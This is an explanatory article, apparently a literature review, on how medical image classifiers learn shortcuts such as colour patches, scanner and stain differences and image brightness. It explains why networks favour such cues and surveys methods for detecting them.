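The best-measured shortcut in skin images comes from the elliptical coloured patches that serve as colour calibration charts in some photographs. These patches appear in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a large public collection of close-up photographs of moles and other lesions. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. The patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so a model could rely on a patch alone to classify a lesion as benign.

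To test for this, the researchers trained a standard network and then altered its test images. They used a second network to paint artificial skin over the patches in benign images, and they copied patches into malignant images. They excluded any image where the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 malignant images. They then trained a new model on images with every patch painted over and repeated the tests.

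| Test images | Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their patches | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same, patches painted over | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| The same, patches inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Adding a patch made the original model miss about 78% of the cancers it had previously caught. To check whether the patches were hiding useful skin, the researchers painted artificial skin over the same areas of the malignant images. This caused no comparable drop in detection, so the patch itself was responsible.

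Painting over the patches in the training images only partly fixed the problem. The retrained model no longer needed a patch to recognise a benign lesion, but it still missed many cancers when a patch was inserted into the image. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches now disrupted the model's predictions because its training images contained none. If so, the model no longer linked patches with benign lesions, but its errors would be just as dangerous for a patient photographed beside a patch.

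The patches also made the original model look better than it was, though by less than the drop in sensitivity might suggest. If nearly half the benign images had lost their patches, its specificity on the full test set would have fallen from 0.750 to about 0.65, and Youden's J from 0.65 to 0.55.

The retrained model correctly classified more than 99% of the benign images that had originally contained patches, but only 59% of the other benign images. Nauta and colleagues think the patches may occur mostly beside lesions that are obviously harmless. The two groups of images could also differ in camera, lighting or skin colour, and painting over the patches would not remove those differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

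DeGrave and colleagues later examined such properties more directly, using a generative model to make copies of skin images that were altered until a classifier reversed its prediction about melanoma. Dermatologists then described how the copies differed from the originals. Across five classifiers, some differences were medically sensible, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion, but others were not, such as the colour balance of the picture and the texture of the surrounding skin. This is better evidence about whole-image colour than the patches provide, but a generated copy can differ from its original in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much each difference mattered.

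### A dark border that the network adds

The processing inside a network, rather than the camera, can create a shortcut. Many image networks compute each output from a small neighbourhood of pixels. At the edge of an image, part of that neighbourhood is missing, so networks usually fill the gap with zeros, the value of black. Lin and colleagues showed how this padding misled a model that outlines skin lesions.

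The researchers used ISIC images in which photographers had placed most lesions near the centre. Pixels close to the zeros added around the edge therefore nearly always belonged to the background, and the model learned to label them as background. The researchers then cut the images into quarters, which put many lesions against an edge. The model's outlines became less accurate towards the border, and it marked hardly any pixels at the very edge as part of a lesion. A second model, trained on quartered images, did equally well across the whole image.

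This correction takes very little effort, because it needs no new images and no one has to identify a suspicious object. But fewer than 15% of the papers on outlining skin lesions since 2014 had used random cropping, according to a survey that Lin and colleagues cite.

### Stain and scanner in tissue slides

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue, usually in shades of pink and purple, so that they can see the cells. The shade depends on the laboratory's dyes and methods, and the scanner that digitises the slide also affects its colour and sharpness. In 2021, Howard and colleagues studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of slides from many hospitals. They found that neural networks could easily identify which hospital had submitted a slide, even after the researchers had applied standard methods for evening out the colours.

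The hospitals also differed in their patients' survival, tumour stage and genetic mutations, so recognising the hospital helped a model predict all of these. When slides from the same hospital appear in both training and test data, the model's score is therefore too high, as with person leakage. Howard and colleagues addressed this by assigning all of each hospital's slides to either the training or the test data. This gives a fairer estimate of the model's performance, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the hospital's colours.

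In 2025, de Jong and colleagues tested ten more recent pathology models, which learn from very large numbers of slides before anyone trains them for a particular diagnosis. All ten still strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from, and only one encoded the biology of the tissue more strongly than the centre, by a small margin. As with race in X-rays, this does not prove that every diagnostic model built on them uses the information, but a model could use it as a cue whenever one centre supplies more of the cancer cases than another.

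### Retinal photographs and a perfect score for autism

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, reported an AUC, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of 1.00 for detecting autism from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The study included 479 children and adolescents with autism and 479 without, matched for age and sex. The researchers never put photos of the same person in both the training and test sets, so the result cannot be explained by the model recognising people it had already seen.

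The team recruited the autistic participants through a Seoul hospital's child psychiatry department between April and October 2022. For the comparison group, they used existing photos from the same hospital's eye department, taken between December 2007 and February 2023. If these were spread evenly over that period, only about 4% would come from the same months as the autism photos.

The two groups' images also looked different before processing. Most of those from the comparison group had panels at the top or bottom with details such as age, sex and examination date. The researchers cropped these panels from all the images used to detect autism. Cropping would not remove differences in exposure, colour balance, sharpness or file compression, and the panels suggest that the two sets of photos had gone through different software.

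The researchers had reason to expect a real sign of autism, because earlier studies had found that the retina's nerve fibre layer was thinner on average in autistic people. The researchers' heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image matters to the model, highlighted the optic disc, the pale area where those fibres leave the eye. When they blacked out all but the most important tenth of each image, the AUC was still 1.00.

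A shortcut based on the whole image would also produce that result. A different colour balance changes every part of a photo, so a tenth of the photo would be enough to detect it. The optic disc is normally the brightest part of the retina, and differences in exposure could be especially clear there. A heat map shows which part of the image the model used, but not whether it used the anatomy of the nerve or the colour of the light.

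A difference in group averages is also not enough by itself for a perfect score. By the formula used earlier for photo colour, an AUC that rounds to 1.00 requires the groups' average model scores to differ by about 3.6 standard deviations. The largest difference between patients and volunteers in Hänsel and colleagues' Instagram study was about 1 standard deviation.

The score is suspicious because clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and some of the diagnoses used as labels are bound to be wrong. A model that perfectly detected a true biological sign would disagree with those labels, so its measured accuracy would fall below 100%. The model would match even the mistaken labels if it instead detected how the photos were made, because it would be identifying which group each person had been recruited into.

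The team also trained models to distinguish severe from milder autism, using only photos of the autistic participants, which came from one source and were all taken in the same seven months. The AUC was 0.74 with severity scores from a trained examiner and 0.44, no better than chance, with scores from a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in. Neither result matched the perfect scores for detecting autism, which suggests that those scores may have depended on differences between photo sources. The comparison doesn't prove this, because severity may be harder to detect than autism and the models had far fewer photos to learn from.

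Kim and colleagues list their use of a single hospital as a limitation but also as an advantage, because it controlled for differences in how the photos were taken. A single hospital would control for those differences only if both groups were photographed with the same equipment and settings at about the same time. The best test would be to photograph new participants from both groups in the same months with one camera. A simpler test would be to check, in the existing data, whether the model's scores for the comparison group rise as the dates of their photos approach 2022.

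### Which cues did researchers actually change?

The strongest evidence comes from images in which researchers altered the cue itself, and much of it concerns cues they could add, move or erase. That contrast, scanner and photographic settings mislead models is mostly inferred from a drop in accuracy on images from elsewhere or from how the data were assembled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, changed the contrast of X-rays to validate the detectors, but did not test whether doing so would reverse the COVID-19 model's diagnosis.

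| Task | Suspected cue | Evidence that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer (Nauta and colleagues) | Coloured patches | Altered images: sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191 |
| Melanoma (DeGrave and colleagues) | Colour balance, surrounding skin | Altered images, though several features changed together |
| Outlining skin lesions (Lin and colleagues) | Zeros added at the border | Altered images: lesions moved to the edge were missed |
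| Pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | Hospital | Inferred: AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82 elsewhere |
| COVID-19 (Zhang and colleagues) | Contrast and sharpness | Inferred: AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.6 elsewhere, and the cue was present in the training data |
| Tumour features (Howard and colleagues) | Stain and scanner | Inferred: scores were too high when training and test data shared hospitals |
| Autism (Kim and colleagues) | Date, camera or software | Inferred from the origin of the photos alone, with no test at another hospital |

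## Why do models learn brightness and colour before harder features?

Many of the images in these studies contained both a shortcut and real signs of disease, so a model could have learned either. Models often learn the shortcut because each training step changes every weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error at that moment. The model therefore learns first the features that lower the error quickly, even if others would lower it further in the end. Researchers call this preference for easy rules simplicity bias.

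### A small difference in every pixel

Suppose half the X-rays in a set come from ill patients. These X-rays are 2 grey levels brighter than the others, on a scale from 0 to 255, and each contains a lesion 20 levels brighter than its surroundings. The lesion covers 400 of the image's 50,176 pixels (224 × 224).

The simplest possible model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If all weights start at zero, the first training step makes each one proportional to the average difference between ill and healthy images at that pixel. The gap this opens between the scores of ill and healthy images is proportional to the sum of the squared differences:

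- Brightness: 50,176 × 2² ≈ 201,000
- Lesion, always in the same place: 400 × 20² = 160,000
- Lesion, equally often in any of 100 separate places: 160,000 / 100 = 1,600

A difference in brightness that few people would notice therefore counts for more than an obvious lesion, and over 100 times more if the lesion's position varies. Most image networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which reduces the effect of varying positions, but they still have to learn what a lesion looks like.

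*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green so that the colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for most of the variation in the raw pixel values, and networks tend to learn high-variance features early.

### Two features and one training step

In a smaller example, the easy feature is also the less reliable one. The data contain equal numbers of ill and healthy people, labelled +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. Brightness is +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the label 85% of the time. The lesion feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The model is a logistic regression with both weights at zero.

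| | Brightness | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight after the first step | 3 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 2.1 | 1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.9 |
| Relative contribution to the score (weight × size) | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Contribution after full training | ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.7 | ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9 |

A feature's size affects the prediction twice, because a larger feature gets a larger weight during training and is then multiplied by that weight. After the first training step, brightness always contributes more to the prediction than the lesion feature does, so the model follows brightness in every case and is right 85% of the time. At a hospital where brightness is unrelated to the disease, the model's accuracy is 50%, although the lesion feature would still indicate the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients there.

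The last row assumes that the two features' errors are independent, so the best possible model adds their log-odds. The model's prediction now follows the lesion feature in every case, and accuracy is 95% at both hospitals.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) applies the same comparison to linear models, for data in which the harder feature always matches the label. The easy feature dominates if its size × (2 × its agreement with the label − 1) exceeds the harder feature's size. In simulations, the models' behaviour changed at the predicted threshold.

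### Early stopping, weight penalties and small datasets

With a learning rate of 0.1, the lesion feature takes about 80 steps to overtake brightness. Until then, accuracy stays at exactly 85% on both training and validation data. Developers often stop training when validation results no longer improve, to avoid overfitting. A developer who watched only accuracy would probably stop too soon here, while the underlying error measure was still falling.

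A penalty on large weights, another common guard against overfitting, can make a model's reliance on brightness permanent. Adding 1 to the score requires a brightness weight of 1/3 or a lesion weight of 1. Because the penalty depends on the square of the weight, using the lesion feature incurs nine times the penalty. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, brightness still determines every prediction for any λ above about 0.095, however long training lasts. This is a very strong penalty for image networks, where λ is often below 0.001.

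Small datasets also make it hard to tell which feature is more reliable, because only the cases where the two disagree can show this, and they disagree in only 18.5% of cases. In a sample of 20 images, brightness has about a one in five chance of doing at least as well as the lesion feature. In a sample of 200, the chance is below one in a thousand.

A network also has to work out the harder feature from pixels, which takes more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a problem of compression. Their ideal learner picks the rule with the smallest total cost:

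total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of images × bits per image to encode the labels, given the rule

In the two-feature example, a label takes 0.61 bits to encode if the rule uses brightness alone and 0.29 bits if it uses the lesion feature alone. If the lesion rule took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the total for the rule and the labels would become shorter with the lesion rule at about 3,100 images.

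The researchers tested the theory on coloured digits by training networks from scratch on datasets of different sizes. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the shape of the digit. Across their set-ups, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

More data can also do harm, because it favours whichever rule predicts best in the source data, which may not be the intended one. In another version, each image had a small watermark in its last column of pixels, which predicted the label better than the digit did but came in many patterns. Networks used the digit at intermediate training-set sizes and the watermark once they had enough images to learn its patterns. A scanner's faint signature might likewise be harmless in a pilot study but become a shortcut in a much larger dataset.

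### Why longer training may not help a neural network

In the two-feature example, enough training fixes the problem unless the penalty is strong, but neural networks can keep relying on the easy feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked two pictures into one image. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, and the other had a 1 above a photo of a truck. Four widely used networks learned to tell the classes apart perfectly. Swapping the photos at random had no effect on their predictions, while swapping the digits reduced them to chance. The networks made no use of the photos, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone.

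In a second test, on artificial data, a simple feature allowed 95% accuracy. Several complex features allowed 100%, but each required the model to divide a scale into seven alternating bands. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100%. When the simple feature was also present, they used only that feature and stayed at about 95%. In the team's experiments, weight penalties, dropout (switching off random units during training) and combining several networks did not remove the bias towards simple features. The gap in difficulty between the features was far larger than it would usually be in a medical image, and Shah and colleagues present the idea that the result extends to real data as a conjecture.

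In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that earlier work had mixed. A feature's predictivity is how often it points to the right label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it. They generated data in which the harder feature had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easier one had a predictivity of up to 0.9 and a larger scale. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might use the easier one to some extent, so the researchers measured only how much more a model relied on it than an ideal classifier would.

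Trained linear models showed little excess reliance, which agrees with the end point of the two-feature example. Adding a single layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, was enough to create a bias, and deeper networks were more biased. When the features differed enough in scale, networks relied more on the less predictive one.

Shortcuts persist partly because images the network already classifies confidently cause almost no change in its weights. Only the exceptions, such as dark X-rays of ill patients, still push it towards a better rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a case where the label depended on whether two inputs were equal, so it could not be predicted from either input alone. A third input agreed with the label most of the time. They proved that a small network learns the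 third input first. If exceptions are rare enough, the network is then right on nearly all typical cases and wrong on nearly all exceptions, even with roughly as much data as it would have needed to learn the true rule without a shortcut.

When exceptions were more common, their simulations showed some units picking up the true rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified version with one unit, the harder feature grows at the rate

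R = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ) / λ)

where λ is now the share of exceptions. R is 0.44 when 15% of cases are exceptions, 0.091 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. The harder feature therefore grows about five times more slowly at 1% than at 15%, and 32 times more slowly at 0.1%. Müller and Berens also found, on chest X-rays and retinal scans, that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly it was tied to the diagnosis in the training data.

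### Is colour always the easiest feature?

A network's layers encode colour before any training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) passed images that varied in shape, texture and colour through networks with random weights. A linear readout of the upper layers could identify the colour perfectly, the shape less well and the texture least well. They then trained networks on images where shape and colour each predicted the class. Afterwards, colour was almost perfectly readable, while shape was harder to read from some layers than before training.

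Networks do not necessarily use every readable feature. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested directly which features networks use. In their training images, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. In the test images, they mixed these properties, so that an image might have the colour of one class and the shape of another. All three types of network classified by colour almost every time. When the researchers left colour out, the networks used size instead.

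Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more combinations of weights produce a colour rule than a shape rule, so training is more likely to reach a colour rule. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a related view, that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions because of units such as ReLU.

Hermann and colleagues found the same tendency in more natural pictures. They trained networks to recognise types of bird in a dataset where land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water. Removing the background's colour or shrinking the background improved accuracy for land birds on water and water birds on land. The networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, also relied on the background.

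How easy a feature is to learn depends on how it appears in the particular images, so colour does not always come first. Shah and colleagues' networks used the shape of a black-and-white digit and ignored the colour photo paired with it. On photos of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the class, Scimeca and colleagues found a preference for ethnicity but no dominant cue. Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred shape to texture, whereas earlier research found that networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture.

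Surface properties other than colour and brightness also matter. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, described each image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and used two filters to remove some of them. One filter removed the finest waves, which blurred the picture. The other removed a random tenth of all the waves, which left speckles and sometimes shifted the colours. People could still recognise the objects. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network on small photos of ten kinds of object.

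| Trained on | Tested on originals | Tested on blurred | Tested on randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Blurred | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap, 28 percentage points, was the same in a 92-layer network, so depth did not help. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of concepts. The table does not fully support this conclusion, because the network trained on blurred photos did well on the originals. The filters were also unrelated to the class, so the experiment shows how fragile the learned rules were, but not that the networks had used a surface statistic as a stand-in for the label.

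### Architecture, training order and pretraining

Scimeca and colleagues' colour result held for both older designs and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar results across designs for texture. In one condition, texture usually matched the shape that networks had to name. When texture and shape later conflicted, a small convolutional network named the right shape in 5.6% of images and a small transformer in 3.8%.

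The order of training mattered more than the network's design. When the researchers first trained the convolutional network on images with random textures, its accuracy on the conflicting images rose to 81%. Degrading the early images worked less well when texture still predicted shape. This supports the idea that features that are predictive at the start of training have a lasting advantage.

The training algorithm also affects which features a model learns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of digits and compared standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns different features at more similar rates. Gradient descent performed better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon performed better when the pixel was bright.

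Pretraining can change which features are easy to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned part of what it needs to describe complex features, so it should need fewer labelled images to use them. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), networks trained first on line drawings and then on colour photos relied more on shape and less on texture than networks trained only on photos.

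Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Classification* that a standard transformer could classify a breast ultrasound image correctly even when the patches most similar to its overall summary of the image lay outside the lesion. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, tended to pick out the lesion. Pretraining the transformer to outline lesions, or to match images with medical descriptions, shifted the most similar patches towards the lesion. These similarity maps are weaker evidence than tests that alter the image, because a patch can resemble the network's summary without having caused the diagnosis.

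### The Instagram model had little else to learn

The only information Reece and Danforth's depression model received about what the photos showed was a rough count of faces. Simplicity bias therefore does not explain why the model used colour, because it had no harder visual features to learn instead.

Scale cannot explain it either, because the random forest behind their accuracy figures uses only the order of the values. Tripling every brightness value would leave its predictions unchanged. With longer training or more photos, the model could have made better use of the features they chose, but it could not have learned a sign of depression that those features left out.

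## How can one find out whether a model relies on brightness or colour?

Some checks for a brightness or colour shortcut take minutes, while others require training more than a hundred networks or getting data from a second hospital's patients. Several of the quick checks show only that the data contain a cue, which a model may or may not use. To show that a model uses the cue, researchers have to compare its output on images that differ in that cue.

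### Predicting the diagnosis from averages alone

The easiest test requires no changes to the full model. Researchers compute each image's mean brightness, saturation and hue, fit a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis from those values, and compare its AUC on held-out images with the full model's. If the two are close, the full model's score is no evidence that the model has learned anything subtler than brightness and colour.

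Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on COVIDx, using contrast and sharpness detectors. The detectors were trained on X-rays with no abnormal findings, so they could not have learned signs of disease. In a regression fitted to the diagnosis, by contrast, mean brightness could predict pneumonia because the disease whitens the lungs, as well as because of differences in X-ray exposure.

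The same comparison works with information from outside the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) predicted five chest conditions from the patient's birth year, sex and position relative to the X-ray beam. The AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. A network that scored 0.77 for an enlarged heart would therefore be no better at predicting it than these three facts alone.

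The simple model's AUC alone is not enough to tell whether the full model relies on brightness or colour. If the AUC is low, the full model may still use something the averages miss, such as the brightness of the corners, and if it is high, the full model may be using better evidence. An easy further check is to correlate the two models' scores among healthy people only. Across everybody, the scores would correlate even if the models used unrelated evidence, because both sets of scores follow the diagnosis. Healthy people all have the same diagnosis, so it can't produce a correlation among them. If those with the darkest images also get the highest scores from the full model, it is probably responding to darkness or to something that goes with it.

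### Hiding the anatomy

If a model can still diagnose lung disease after researchers have blacked out the lungs in the X-ray, it must be using something else. Sourget and colleagues tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained networks on five versions of the images: one whole, two with the lungs blacked out, and two with everything except the lungs blacked out. In each pair, one version followed the outline of the lungs and the other used a rectangle around them. The rectangle matters because an outline leaves the shape of the lungs visible.

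When the researchers tested networks on images masked in the same way as their training images, the AUC for fluid around the lungs was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle missing, the lowest AUC among the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia.

Some real signs of disease lie outside the lungs. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and fluid can extend past their outline. The team therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to examine a sample of the masked images. In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart. A network may detect real signs that a doctor misses, but the margins of an X-ray are unlikely to contain enough of them to explain these scores.

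Retraining on masked images shows what a network can learn from the margins. The team also tested how networks already trained on whole X-rays handled masked images. For all five conditions, these networks did better on X-rays without the lungs than on the lungs alone, where the AUC for three conditions was near or below chance. Part of this difference may be because the images of lungs alone were less familiar. Judging by the numbers that the network computed from the images, X-rays without lungs resembled whole X-rays more closely than lungs alone did (0.90 against 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match).

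Masking the anatomy cannot show that a model relied on brightness in particular, because the margins also show text, pacemakers and the patient's posture. Even if the AUC falls to chance, the model may still use a colour or brightness shortcut, because a change in exposure also affects the anatomy, where the model could detect it.

### Keeping only a patch of background

A network that can classify tiny patches of an image is probably relying on colour, brightness or fine texture, because the patches have room for little else. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut five patches of 20 × 20 pixels from every image in 13 public cancer datasets, one from each corner and one from the centre. They trained four common types of network on each set of patches. Accuracy reached 93%, although the researchers describe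 the patches as having no clinical content. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports that Dhar and Shamir had earlier trained a network on blank-looking patches of background. Its accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 3.57% for guessing.

The description of the cancer patches is too strong, because microscope images of breast tissue can show tissue in the corners too, and the centre of a mole photograph usually shows the mole. Chance level isn't always 50%. In one of the breast datasets, 1,437 of 2,081 images show cancer, so answering "cancer" every time would be right 69% of the time. High accuracy is most informative when it comes from the corners of skin photographs or X-rays and clearly exceeds the share of the more common class.

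Training a network on patches can reveal a cue in the dataset, but not whether a model trained on the full images uses it. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), a study of agricultural images, tests this more directly by passing patches through networks already trained on full images, without retraining them. Accuracy above chance must come from something the networks learned from the full images. Accuracy at chance is only weak evidence that the networks ignore the cue, because a patch enlarged from 20 to 224 pixels across looks nothing like the training images.

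### Why heat maps miss colour

Researchers often use heat maps to look for shortcuts. But as in the autism study, a heat map can highlight an area without showing which property of that area the model uses.

Suppose a model's score is the mean brightness of the image. Every pixel then has the same weight, so a map of how strongly the score responds to each pixel is flat. Some methods multiply each pixel's weight by its brightness, which produces a copy of the image. Methods that black out one region at a time also highlight bright areas, because covering a bright region lowers the mean more than covering a dark one. On a retinal photograph, these last two kinds of map would highlight the bright optic disc, and a doctor might conclude that the model was relying on the optic nerve.

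Sourget and colleagues found signs of this kind of error in networks for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. The networks initially seemed sound:

| Retinal photographs used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole | 0.68 |
| Only the disc visible | 0.78 |
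| Disc blacked out | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc blacked out | 0.44 |

SHAP, a method that estimates each region's contribution by covering parts of the image, also highlighted the disc. The team then enlarged the visible area around the disc in one class of images but not in the other. The AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so its output depended heavily on the size of the visible area. Training on disc-shaped cut-outs may have led this network to use size, so the result raises doubts about the whole-image network but doesn't prove that it also relies on size. Sourget and colleagues add that SHAP, which explains one image at a time, may miss cues spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's noise.

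Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on models in which they had planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check whether a model relied on one of these cues, they added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

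When the researchers knew which cue to look for, heat maps could reveal a tag or stripes but worked less well for blur. They then tested the case where nobody suspects the cue, by examining explanations for images without it. None of the methods could reliably tell models that relied on the cue from normal ones. Heat maps could also wrongly suggest that a normal model depended on a cue.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about the cue could not detect the faulty models with any of the explanations. Among those who had been warned, only one type of explanation helped, and only with visible cues. It measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance. The study did not plant a shortcut in overall brightness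 or colour. The most similar cue it tested was blur, which was also the hardest to find. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds do so.

Achara and colleagues used OSCAR, a method meant for cues that people cannot see, to compare a suspect model with a balanced one and a sex classifier. OSCAR divides each image into blocks, ranks them by their importance to each model and takes each block's median rank over the test set. It then measures the correlation between the suspect model's ranking and the sex classifier's, after accounting for the balanced model's. For chest X-ray models trained on data where sex almost determined the diagnosis, this correlation was about 0.9 with one network design and 0.8 with another.

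OSCAR can thus flag a cue that is spread across the image, but it locates such cues poorly. The implicated blocks clustered around the lower face in photos of faces but were scattered in chest X-rays. When the researchers reduced the influence of these blocks, one network's accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% on faces but only from 26% to 30% on X-rays. The method also requires images that line up with one another, which is roughly true of chest X-rays but not of holiday photos.

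### Changing the brightness and watching the score

Researchers can test reliance on brightness more directly by changing an image's brightness and recording any change in the model's score. They don't need to retrain the model, and they can alter brightness, contrast or saturation by a known amount with simple arithmetic on the pixels.

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested networks that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists. They rotated and flipped the test images and altered their brightness and contrast. In one set of 101 lesions, these changes moved the scores of 16 across the cut-off for action. The share of lesions affected in this way ranged from 6.5% to 22% across the test sets. This surprised the researchers, because the networks had trained on images altered in the same ways.

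The published percentages pool all four kinds of change, so they don't show how many predictions flipped because of brightness or contrast. They also measure how unstable the predictions are, which is different from reliance on a shortcut. If the network had learned that dark means melanoma, darkening the photos should push most scores the same way, rather than raising some and lowering others. Ordinary variation between photos may matter even more. Different photos led to different decisions for 24 of 79 lesions that staff had photographed more than once during a visit.

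The size of the change matters too. Suppose that brightening every X-ray by 10 grey levels raises the average score by 0.05, and that ill patients' X-rays are 2 levels brighter than healthy ones. If the effect is proportional, then:

share of the score gap due to brightness = (0.05 / 10) × 2 = 0.01

If the average scores of the ill and healthy groups differ by 0.40, brightness accounts for about 2.5% of that gap. A network's scores can therefore shift visibly after a large change in brightness, even if brightness contributes little to its results on real data. A small average effect could also hide a large one in a subgroup, such as images close to the cut-off.

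A counterfactual image is a copy of an image with one property changed and the rest kept the same. Researchers can change brightness with arithmetic, but they need an image generator to imitate a different camera, which may affect colour, sharpness and noise together. Sourget and colleagues cite two such methods, both of which edit only a chosen area of the image. That works for a pacemaker but not for a colour cast, which covers the whole image. A generator may also change several properties at once, as in the audit of melanoma classifiers described earlier.

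Even an exact change in brightness can obscure signs of disease. Brightening an X-ray may make a faint patch of pneumonia disappear, so a change in the model's score is not always a mistake. Altering only the area outside the lungs avoids this problem but creates an image that no X-ray machine would produce.

### Comparing cases where the cue and the diagnosis conflict

Existing images can serve as a natural experiment if some ill people lack the cue or some healthy people have it. For brightness, researchers could split the ill and the healthy groups each into a darker and a brighter half. If darkness is associated with illness in the training data, they would compute one AUC for darker images of ill people against brighter images of healthy people, and another for brighter images of ill people against darker images of healthy people. A model that used only brightness would have an AUC of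 1 in the first comparison and 0 in the second. A model that ignored brightness should have about the same AUC in both, unless the darker images also came from more severe cases.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, made a similar comparison for collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with chest drains. They trained networks on X-rays from the CheXpert collection and tested them on other CheXpert images and on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each test used 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The table gives the AUCs for networks trained on 24,000 images.

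| X-rays with a collapsed lung | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The networks did worse on patients without a drain, who have not yet had this treatment and for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. The comparison does not show that the drain alone caused the difference, because patients with and without one may also differ in how badly the lung has collapsed. It also included no healthy lungs with drains, so it did not test whether a drain would lead the networks to diagnose a collapsed lung in a patient without one.

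When a cue nearly always agrees with the diagnosis, few cases show the two in conflict. In the skewed X-ray data that Achara and colleagues created, only 50 of 10,000 images went against the pattern. A test set of 1,000 images with the same mix would contain about five of them, too few for a reliable estimate. The team avoided this problem by building a balanced test set, which requires a much larger pool of images.

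### Encoding a cue is not the same as using it

Before its final step, a neural network reduces an image to a list of numbers called an embedding. To test whether the embedding encodes which camera took the image, researchers freeze the network and train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the camera from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the embedding contains that information, but the network's final step may not use it.

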